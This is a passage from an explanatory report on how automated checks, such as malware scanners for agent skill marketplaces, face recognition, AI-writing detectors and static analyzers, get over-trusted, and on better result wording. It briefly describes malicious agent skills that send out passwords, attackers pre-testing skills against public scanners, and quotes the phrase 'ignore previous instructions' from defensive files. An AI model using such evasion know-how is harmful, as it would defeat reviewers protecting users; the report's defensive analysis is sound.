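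Without a gate, there is often no review at all, and ClawHub had none when the first malicious skills arrived. The case for a gate is therefore strong, especially for known threats. But something that gets through the gate does not necessarily deserve a "Pass".

### When a gate is sound

An automatic decision is easier to defend if someone can undo it. ClawHub can reverse a block within hours if a publisher complains. An approval is much harder to reverse, because removing a malicious skill tomorrow won't recover the passwords it sends out today. In the first version of the gate, ClawHub published each skill before scanning it, which was the wrong order. From June 2026, OpenClaw completed the checks before publication.

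A gate also needs a separate path for material that the scanner did not examine. Koc and colleagues counted 1,813 skills whose VirusTotal result was out of date or missing as "not positive". That is reasonable when measuring how often scanners agree, but it would be a mistake in an approval rule. A rule that approves anything not flagged would let all 1,813 through, so the rule also needs to require a current scan.

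ClawHub now has such a path for at least one kind of file. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that one of ClawHub's scanners, made by Tencent, cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent releases a fix. This blocks some harmless skills, but their publishers can usually leave the compiled files out. A similar rule for oversized files would have stopped the skill with 22 megabytes of padding. The page also lists "Pending" and "Error" as statuses separate from "Pass".

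Finally, whoever runs the gate should test it on skills already known to be bad to learn roughly how much it misses. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is a free program for doing this with several scanners and benchmarks.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, tested a gate at the firm Workloft that refuses any skill with a high or critical finding from SkillSpector, which they ran without its AI component. The gate blocked nine of the ten malicious skills they had written for the test. With only ten trials, the true block rate could be anywhere from about 55% to more than 99%, and attackers may write skills unlike those a defender invents.

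They also ran the scanner on the 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that they use or might use, and read all 276 high or critical findings. None was malicious, 7 accurately described risky settings, and 269 were false alarms. Some of the flagged files quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to tell an agent not to obey it. They counted another 5,174 findings separately because all came from one rule. A gate like this is tolerable if somebody reviews the alarms once and records the result, as Workloft does in its nightly scan.

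A measured miss rate also goes out of date. A gate that catches every copy of February's fake prerequisites could still miss a new trick in March, and an attacker can test a skill against public scanners before publishing it.

### Face-recognition matches that led to arrests

For the same reason, it is hard to justify acting automatically on a flag that concerns a person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned his old driving-licence photo. Their report stated in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

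After the match, the detective had Williams's photo placed in a line-up of six and shown to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and the police obtained an arrest warrant. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up was hardly independent of the software's match. The software had chosen Williams out of a very large database because his photo resembled the man in the video. A person who compares the same photo with the same video is likely to see the resemblance too. The detective needed something that did not depend on Williams's face, such as evidence of where he was that day.

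His case was not unique. In 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people identified by face recognition without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, mostly against the departments' own policies. The caveat on the match report was clear and prominent, but officers could still use the match however they liked.

### AI-writing scores as evidence of cheating

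Universities have made a similar mistake with software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. Turnitin, which makes a widely used detector, advises teachers not to act against a student on its score alone. The score is also easy to misread. A score of 80% means that the software classified 80% of the text as AI-written, not that there is an 80% chance the student cheated.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC, it asked accused students for notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. In effect, the university presumed students guilty based on a detector's estimate. It dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating, and it stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

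Low error rates don't remove the problem. Vanderbilt University switched off the same detector in 2023. Turnitin had put its false alarm rate at 1%, and Vanderbilt calculated that at this rate about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before would have been wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector with that false alarm rate catches 80% of AI-written essays. If one essay in ten is AI-written, about 10% of the flagged students are innocent, and if one in 50 is, 38% are. In either case, a flag would not be enough for a finding of misconduct, though it could justify asking the student to talk through the essay.

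### Whether human sign-off restores the limits

People made the decisions in Detroit and at the universities, so human approval does not by itself restore a caveat lost earlier in the process. Reviewers tend to defer to the tool, and many have little time to do anything else. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) covers research by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which found that nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully verifying them, citing lack of time.

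A reviewer's sign-off is a useful check when the reviewer can refuse without penalty and has evidence that the tool did not use. A teacher who knows a student's earlier work has such evidence. A ClawHub user who reads the whole script after an AI reviewer saw only part of it also has such evidence, though few users will read the whole script for a tool that summarises videos.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain uses in areas such as policing and education. A marketplace's malware scanner would not normally fall into it. Under the current text of the oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to "remain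 aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

That is a fairly weak duty. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still have only 30 seconds to review each case. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and they still missed dangerous medicines more often when an alert failed to appear.

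Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two officers who compare the same photo with the same video would arguably satisfy the rule, but both could make the mistake that the contractor made in Detroit.

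The two-person rule also exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence first. When two faces look similar, requiring that evidence is a better safeguard than adding a second reviewer, who might repeat the error.

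Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

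## Result formats and wording that state what was checked

People who oversee an automated check can allow for its limits only if the result shows those limits. Toolmakers decide what a result shows when they choose its words, symbols and data fields.

VirusTotal has avoided calling files "clean" and has kept timeouts separate from "undetected" results. It says that it produces no verdicts of its own and leaves the decision to users and security vendors. The second number in a score such as 0/60 counts only the scanners that reviewed the file, so a reader can see that 0/45 rests on fewer results than 0/60.

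VirusTotal marks an undetected file with a green tick, which is less precise than the word "undetected" because people commonly use a green tick to mean "correct" or "approved". It also shows a community score based on users' votes, and it says a green score reflects harmlessness. The same color therefore has two meanings in one report.

### What people read into the browser padlock

The best evidence on how people read a reassuring symbol comes from the padlock that web browsers show beside a site's address. The padlock means that the connection uses HTTPS, which stops outsiders from reading or altering the data, but not that the people who run the site are honest. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), by members of Google's Chrome security team, notes that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS and so display the padlock too.

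In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Each respondent saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the usual padlock, a "tune" icon (which many apps use for settings) or no icon, and said whether they would probably continue with an order. They then saw the panel that Chrome opens when a user clicks the icon, with its message that the connection is secure, and answered again.

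| Icon | Would probably order | Same question, people who had mentioned the padlock or its absence | Those people after seeing the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 78% |

At the end, the researchers asked everyone what the padlock means. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, such as that it is safe to enter data on the site, and 30% chose only other promises. The 11% is a strict measure because it excludes anyone who also ticked "the website is secure", which some people may have meant as a loose description of the connection. Loose wording is less likely to explain the 30%, who did not choose connection security at all. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports that a later study of UK adults found even less understanding, at 5%.

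Von Zezschwitz and colleagues argue that browsers should explain connection security in the panel, where there is room for words. Their results support this less than they suggest. The panel made people more willing to buy, but a fraudulent shop with HTTPS would have had the same panel. All the respondents had seen the panel's accurate sentence about the connection before they explained the padlock, yet most still thought the padlock meant more than that. The survey also asked people to think about trust, which they may rarely do while shopping, so any icon probably has a smaller effect in practice.

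In 2023, Google announced that it would replace the padlock in Chrome with the tune icon, partly because the new icon does not imply that a site is trustworthy. According to the Chromium Blog, users in an earlier experiment opened the site controls more often with a neutral icon and expressed no confusion. Chrome kept a padlock inside the site controls, next to the connection information, and kept marking sites without HTTPS as insecure.

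The change also makes sense because the padlock had become less informative. When few sites used HTTPS, the padlock distinguished some sites from others, but by 2023, over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. A symbol that appears on nearly every honest site and nearly every phishing site barely changes the odds that a site is honest. An analyzer that flags vulnerable and repaired code equally often has the same problem.

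VirusTotal could make a similar change by showing "undetected" in grey and keeping colour for detections. The comparison is imperfect because a browser can determine whether a connection uses HTTPS, while a scanner can't determine whether an undetected file is harmless. Some users would read the lack of a red mark as approval. In the padlock survey, 6% of respondents mentioned the absence of a warning when they explained their judgement of the shop, while 44% mentioned the padlock when they saw one. A grey label would therefore probably still mislead fewer people than a green tick.

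### The six kinds of result in SARIF

A results file can convey more than a single symbol can. *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) defines the standard file format for the results of static analyzers. OASIS, an organisation that develops technical standards, published SARIF so that developers could combine the output of different tools.

Each result in a SARIF file belongs to a rule and can have a property named "kind", which takes one of six values.

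| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The tool evaluated the rule and found no problem | No database query contains unfiltered input |
| fail | The tool found a problem, and a separate "level" gives its severity | A query contains unfiltered input |
| open | The tool evaluated the rule but had too little information to decide | A prover can neither confirm nor rule out a read outside an array |
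| review | A person has to decide | An accessibility checker cannot tell whether a page uses colour alone to highlight information |
| informational | The tool evaluated the rule, and the result does not indicate a problem | The program's compiler was version 10.2.2 |
| notApplicable | The tool did not evaluate the rule because it does not apply | A rule for 32-bit programs, when the program is 64-bit |

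These values separate "we looked and found nothing" from "we could not tell" and "we did not look", whereas a bare "0 findings" could mean any of the three. "Pass" is still ambiguous, though. OASIS defines it as evaluating a rule and finding no problem, but according to a note under "open", proof-based tools use "pass" when they have proved that there is no violation. A pattern matcher that found no match and a prover that covered every possible input can therefore record the same value. To interpret a "pass", the reader has to know what type of tool produced it.

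Suppose an analyzer evaluates 20 rules on the web shop, and the file contains 9 passes, 1 fail, 3 open results, 1 review, 2 informational results and 4 that are not applicable. A dashboard that shows only pass and fail has to count the other ten as one or the other. If everything except "fail" counts as a pass, the shop passes 19 of 20 rules, or 95%. If everything except "pass" counts as a failure, it fails 11 of 20, although the analyzer found only one problem. The manager cannot tell from either number that the tool reached a definite answer on only ten rules, or that four results (the three open ones and the review) need a person's attention.

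A better summary would be "1 problem, 4 undecided, 9 passed". It leaves out the informational and inapplicable results, which rarely call for action. Someone should still occasionally check the inapplicable ones, since a tool that misidentifies a program will skip rules that apply to it.

### Failed and partial runs

Many analyzers record only the problems they find, so a clean run produces no results to label with any of the six kinds. The reader then depends on the fields that describe the run.

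In the SARIF standard, an empty list of results means that the tool detected nothing, while the value "null" means that the tool either never started or stopped before beginning its analysis. Another field, "executionSuccessful", records whether the tool succeeded. It is separate from the exit code because some tools exit with code 1 after a successful scan that found problems. SARIF also has two lists of notifications, one for problems during the run, such as a rule that crashed, and one for problems with the configuration, such as an instruction to disable a rule that does not exist.

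Programmers who build a dashboard by counting results throw all of this away.

| What happened | Results | Other fields | Dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyzer examined everything and found nothing | Empty list | Successful, no notifications | 0 findings |
| The analyzer never started | Null | Not successful | 0 findings |
| The analyzer crashed halfway, before finding anything | Empty list | Not successful, one error | 0 findings |
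| The analyzer skipped 60 files | Empty list | Successful, 60 warnings | 0 findings |

The last row is the web shop's scan, which even a program that follows the standard closely can misreport. If any notification has the level "error", the run counts as failed, and OASIS forbids programs that read the file from assuming that its results are complete. But the toolmaker chooses the level, and if the analyzer logs its parsing failures as warnings, the run can count as successful. Viewers should show users the errors, but they don't have to show the warnings. The standard describes the notifications about a run as mainly for the tool's developers, but the person deciding on the release most needs to know that 60 files went unread.

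Toolmakers could log every skipped file as an error, but most of Tang and colleagues' Semgrep runs had parser or timeout problems. If most runs failed, teams would soon ignore the failures or switch the check off. An "incomplete" status would be more useful, but "executionSuccessful" can only be true or false. A dashboard can identify incomplete runs by checking whether any notification, at any level, concerns a file or rule that the tool skipped.

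A clean SARIF file may also not list the rules that ran. The standard lets a tool include only the rules relevant to the current run. In its example, a tool with hundreds of rules finds violations of two and describes only those two, so a tool that found nothing could describe none. The "isComprehensive" field marks whether the description is complete, and if the field is missing, readers must assume the description is incomplete. Without the full list, readers can't tell from the file whether the analyzer checked for database injection.

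### Coverage figures

Code-scanning products can turn these records into a coverage figure, such as "85% of files scanned", but they can easily count the wrong files. In SARIF, a file marked "analysisTarget" is one that someone instructed the tool to scan. In the web shop, all 400 files would have this mark, including the 60 that failed to parse, so a product that counted the marks would report 100% coverage. To get 85%, it would have to subtract the files that failed to parse, which it can do only if the analyzer names them in the notifications.

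The word "scanned" also needs a definition. Semgrep read the libxml2 file in Tang and colleagues' study but could not parse it properly. Counting that file as scanned would be misleading, and so would counting it as skipped if other rules had worked on parts of it. A product could separately report the files that the tool parsed fully, parsed partly, and skipped.

A tool can also skip one rule on one file after a timeout. With 100 rules and 400 files, there are 40,000 combinations of rule and file, so if a single rule times out on 20 large files, coverage falls by only 0.05%. But if that is the only rule for database injection and those files contain most of the queries, the scan has left most of the queries unchecked for injection. A coverage percentage therefore helps readers notice a change since yesterday, but they need a list of the skipped files and rules to tell whether the gap is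 important.

The label should also include the denominator. A diff-aware scan can truthfully report "100% of files scanned" after examining only the 12 files in a change, which would be 3% of the web shop's repository. "12 of 12 changed files" prevents the confusion and is about as short.

### Scorecard and the trouble with one number

Scorecard is a tool from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software. It runs checks on a project, such as whether maintainers review code before merging it, and scores each one from 0 to 10. It then combines these scores into an aggregate score, which the project can display as a badge.

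The checks mostly concern how people run the project. "SAST", for instance, records whether the project uses a static analyzer, so a project can score well while ignoring everything the analyzer finds. "Vulnerabilities" relies on OSV, a database of reported vulnerabilities. In a sample output, this check scores 10 out of 10 with the explanation "no vulnerabilities detected", but "no known vulnerabilities" would be more accurate.

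Scorecard handles missing evidence better than most tools. If a project has never published a release, Scorecard cannot check whether its releases are signed, so it prints a question mark and the reason, "no releases found". Internally it stores this inconclusive result as −1, which is outside the normal scale. Averaging the raw data without excluding these values lowers a project's average because of a check that did not apply.

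The aggregate is a weighted average. If check i has the score s and the weight w, it is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where the weight is 10 for checks of critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. Scorecard leaves inconclusive checks out of both sums. This has the same effect as giving each of them the average score of the others, so a project's unknowns look as good as its knowns.

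The sample output in the documentation lists 16 checks, of which three are inconclusive. With the published weights, the other 13 give an aggregate of 5.4. If the project published one unsigned release, its signing score would change from a question mark to 0 and the aggregate would drop to 4.9, though its practices would be no worse. The aggregate can also rise without any improvement in the project. OpenSSF's weekly scan of a million projects omits three checks because they take a lot of resources to run at that scale. The sample project scored 0 on two of them and got an inconclusive result on the third, so without them its aggregate would be 6.1.

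The sample output shows 7.9. It lacks some of the current checks, so it probably comes from an older version of Scorecard with different weights. A reader who saw only the badge could not discover this, which is a good reason to put a version and date next to any combined score.

OpenSSF acknowledges these problems. It does not want Scorecard to be a definitive report that all projects should follow, and it notes that the checks produce false positives and false negatives and that an aggregate score does not show which individual practices a project follows. Yet one of the project's stated goals is to automate "trust decisions", and a single number is much more convenient for that than 16 explanations. Users who want an automatic rule will probably choose the number whatever the documentation advises.

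Since version 5, Scorecard has offered an alternative called structured results, which report specific facts. A company that wants to avoid abandoned software can check whether a project's owners have archived it, meaning they have frozen the code, and ignore the score for "Maintained". OpenSSF takes this approach in its own security requirements for projects. Deciding which facts matter is more work for the company than setting a minimum score of 7, but the company then knows what its rule has established, and the rule's meaning will not change when OpenSSF adjusts a weight.

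### The parts of a bounded statement

A bounded statement gives a result and the limits within which it holds. Along with the finding, it needs to state the material checked and any gaps in it, the tool and its rules, the date, and what the check cannot show, so that readers don't apply the result too broadly. It also needs to name the next check worth making, because someone has to act on the finding.

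The table fills in these parts for the web shop, with invented details. Suppose that the 60 unparsed files include the payment code.

| Part | Web shop | Where SARIF can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Material examined | 340 of 400 files, version 7f3c2a of the code | File list and revision number |
| Tool and rules | Analyzer 4.2, default security rules of 30 November | Tool version and rule list |
| Date | 3 December 2026 | Start time of the run |
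| What the tool skipped | 60 files that it could not parse, including the payment code | Notifications |
| What it found | No findings at any severity | Results |
| What it cannot show | That customers cannot open each other's invoices, or that the rules missed nothing | No dedicated field |
| Next check | A manual review of the payment and invoice code | No dedicated field |

The words "at any severity" matter because, if someone has filtered the list, "no high-severity findings" is the most that the statement can claim.

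A manual review may be a better next step than getting the other 60 files to parse. The earlier illustrative analyzer assumed a 20% chance of a flaw before the scan and a €50,000 loss from a missed flaw. If flaws are spread evenly over the files, scanning the other 60 has about a 1% chance of finding one, so the scan is worth about €500. A manual review that finds half of all flaws is worth about €4,300, because it can also catch what the analyzer missed in the 340 files. If the flaw is almost certainly in the unparsed payment code, scanning that code is worth up to about €2,900. A cheap fix to the parser is still worthwhile, but with a weak analyzer it should not replace the review.

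The same calculation shows which limits to mention when space is short. Every version should mention the skipped files, because they are specific to this run and nobody can identify them later from "0 findings". A reader who is about to rely on the result also needs to know about the analyzer's low recall, even though it is the same for every run, because it accounts for most of the remaining doubt.

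### Rewriting "0 findings"

On a dashboard, the message has to fit on a line or two:

> Incomplete: 0 findings in 340 of 400 files. 60 files not parsed (show list). Analyzer 4.2, rules of 30 November. Code version 7f3c2a, scanned 3 December 2026.

The line starts with "Incomplete" because some people will read only the first word and a gate can act on it. It should not be green. It omits the general limits of static analysis because developers would see them every day and soon stop reading them.

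The manager needs fewer technical details and more help with the decision:

> The automated security scan on 3 December read 340 of the shop's 400 files and found no problems in them. It couldn't read the other 60, which include the payment code. Scans like this miss many real flaws, so I'd ask you not to tell customers that the code is secure. I'd like two days before the release for someone to review the payment and invoice code by hand.

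This version leaves out the rule set and the code version, which the manager cannot use, but a link to the full result would let someone else check them. It also names the mistake the manager is most likely to make. If the customer asks about security, the manager can truthfully answer that the company scans its code before each release and has a person review the payment code, as long as that review takes place.

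An AI assistant often gets a broader question, such as "is this file safe?", and the user wants to know whether to open the file. Suppose the assistant has looked up an installer's hash on VirusTotal. A good reply would be:

> I can't confirm that it's safe, but when VirusTotal last checked this exact file on 21 October, none of the 61 scanners that finished flagged it as malware. Another five timed out or couldn't read this type of file. New malware can go undetected for a while. If you got the installer from the maker's own website, running it is a reasonable risk. If it came in an email you weren't expecting, I'd advise against opening it. I can request a new scan now, which would include six more weeks of updates.

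The reply starts with the user's question and uses only facts that the lookup returned. The advice about the source matters most, because the user already knows where the file came from and the scanners did not use that evidence. Offering a new scan is better than recommending one, since the assistant can run it.

The assistant can mention the five scanners only if it receives their statuses. If the software that connects it to VirusTotal passes on just "0 detections", even its best reply will be vaguer. In Jeffries's experiment, repairing the tool's wording removed most unsupported claims about scope and completeness, which suggests that developers should fix that software before they work on the assistant's behavior.

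Bad news usually needs fewer qualifications. If 48 of 61 scanners flag the installer, the reply should begin "No, don't open it". If only one little-known scanner flags it, the assistant should give the count and suggest asking the software's maker about it.

### Too many caveats

A cautious developer might instead train the assistant to reply like this:

> No automated scan can guarantee that a file is safe. Scanners may miss threats, and their results may be incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. We recommend caution and consulting a qualified security professional before opening any file.

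Every sentence in the reply is true and none overstates the result. But the reply would be the same for a file that no scanner flagged, one that 48 scanners flagged, and one that the assistant never looked up, so it gives the user no information about this file. The user is unlikely to hire a security professional to check an installer, so they will either open it anyway or give up on a harmless program.

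Asking whether a sentence would have to change if the scan had gone differently can separate useful caveats from this kind. "Another five timed out" would have to change if all the scanners had finished, but "Results may be incomplete" would not. Some general sentences, such as the warning to the manager that scans miss many real flaws, fail this test but are still worth including because they prevent a specific mistake the reader is about to make. One or two of these are usually enough.

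## Whether warnings, explanations and forced checks reduce over-reliance

An accurate result line helps only if it changes what its readers do. Researchers have tried several ways to change how people respond to results, mostly in experiments where a person answers a question, gets advice from an AI and decides whether to follow it. A measure works well if people reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice. If they reject more of both, it has only made them more suspicious.

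Few of these experiments cover a tool that misses a problem and reports nothing. In most, the AI gave a wrong answer that people could examine, so the measures probably work less well when a scan reports no problems.

### Disclaimers that never change

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a standing disclaimer with two other measures among 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

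One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might lack information about the user's circumstances. A third saw the advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without naming it. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

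| Advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). A ratio of 1 would mean that people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. The improvement could easily be luck, because it was the only significant result in the twelve such comparisons Bo and colleagues made, counting those on the bean jars.

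Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it in long-term use, though they did not test this. They suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, which for a scan could mean only after a degraded run. Even that may be too often, since most of Tang and colleagues' Semgrep runs were degraded. A team might do better to show the warning only when the scan skips files the team has marked as important, such as the payment code.

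### Stated confidence

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence figure can change with each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with high confidence, even when the recommendation was wrong. Low confidence led them to reject correct ones. A confidence figure therefore helps people only if it matches how often the AI is right. People also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high, so a company that designs for user ratings has a reason to overstate the AI's confidence.

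Highlighting uncertain words, as Bo and colleagues did, made people follow both right and wrong advice less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. Let a be the share of right advice among the cases where it differs from the user's own answer. With plain advice, the share of cases in which people make the right choice about following it is

0.66a + 0.44(1 − a)

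and with highlighting it is

0.52a + 0.62(1 − a)

People choose correctly equally often with plain advice and with highlighting when the advice is right about 56% of the time. Highlighting helps when the advice is right less often than that and does harm when it is right more often. If the advice is right 90% of the time, people choose correctly in 64% of cases with plain advice and 53% with highlighting. These figures are rough, because the drop in how often people followed right advice was within the range of chance. But they show how a measure can look good in an experiment where half the advice is wrong and still make things worse for users of a much more accurate tool.

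### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explaining an AI's answers, which many designers expect will help people spot its mistakes, has only a small benefit on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles and found that people with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a separate analysis of 74 studies, in which neither explanations nor stated confidence accounted for why some combinations of people and AI did better than others.

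Explanations can help a lot in some cases even when their average effect is small. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

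One set of experiments used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes the drawn path made no measurable difference, because people could solve those mazes fairly easily on their own. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance. Writing the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help, because following the list took about as much work as solving the maze. In another experiment, a larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

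The researchers then made the errors obvious by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people, so the true rate could be a few percent. The bigger limitation is that software able to color its own error could usually correct it instead. An analyzer can make its skipped files obvious by listing all 60, and a developer who sees the payment folder on the list needs only seconds to notice the gap. But it can't mark the flaws it missed in the other 340 files.

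Explanations in ordinary language are harder to check than a line drawn through a maze. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface linking an AI's claims to their evidence, a study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This helps only when a wrong answer comes with a visibly inconsistent explanation.

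### Explanation formats for radiologists

The largest recent experiment on explanations for experts gave more encouraging results, though its interpretation is open to question. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges because the researchers counted cases with right and wrong explanations separately.

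| Format | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. In the table, radiologists given this reasoning differed from those given no explanation mainly in following right diagnoses more often. They followed wrong ones about as often, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were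 right or all three were wrong. Reasoning may therefore make people more willing to accept good advice without making them much better at catching bad advice.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when the model was wrong, although doctors commonly work from such lists. The percentages count only radiologists who gave the first diagnosis on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so people stop thinking of others. A list of scan findings could have the same effect, and the developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly stayed with the places it had marked.

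### Forced checks

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

The best-known experiment on AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), asked 199 people recruited online to look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement. Some people saw this advice immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence figure. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

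The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, always because it had overlooked the ingredient that mattered. This makes the experiment more relevant to clean scans than most, since a careful person could have noticed that something on the plate was missing from the list. On these questions, 49% of people without AI picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those given immediate advice and an explanation and 27% of those given a forced check. Forced checks reversed a little less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

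Across all questions, however, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forced checks and 56% with immediate advice. The paper doesn't give separate results for right advice, but subtracting the wrong-advice questions from the total gives estimates of about 67% with forced checks and 72% with immediate advice. The loss on right advice was much smaller than the gain on wrong advice, but it applied to three times as many questions.

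Other results are also mixed. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying AI advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in path-finding and spelling tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forced checks did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forced checks among the few measures that help. That is fair for wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues' results don't support it for decisions overall.

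Having people answer before they see advice does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, and those with plain advice still followed wrong advice more than half of the time.

People also like forced checks less. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the interfaces with forced checks as more complex, and they tended to do best on the wrong-advice questions with the designs they trusted and liked least. On the whole task, including the choice of replacement, forced checks clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. In the psychiatric experiment too, the checks failed particularly among people who don't enjoy such thinking. Forced checks may therefore help a company's most careful reviewers more than the others.

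A light forced check for a code scan might ask the developer to name the three riskiest parts of the change before the result appears. The display could then show whether the analyzer had examined them. If the scan had skipped the payment code, a web shop developer who typed "payments" would find out. This check would take under a minute and use information the analyzer already has, but it is an untested proposal.

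### Practice with a tool's failures

There is little evidence that training people by letting them see a tool fail reduces over-reliance. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Medical students in the prescribing experiment made errors despite a warning, which is consistent with this conclusion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all participants a practice round with immediate feedback, in which the AI made one or two mistakes. People still over-relied on it in the largest mazes. Because nobody skipped the practice round, the results don't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without it.

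Newer work mostly recommends such training without testing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving medical students AI-generated lists of diagnoses that include plausible but wrong options, and having trainee doctors state their own reasoning before they see the AI's. This teaches people to examine advice they are shown. To prepare developers for clean scans, a trainer would instead have to plant flaws that the analyzer misses, let the developers read "0 findings", and then show them the flaws. This would at least give them a rough idea of the tool's recall.

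### When the tool reports nothing

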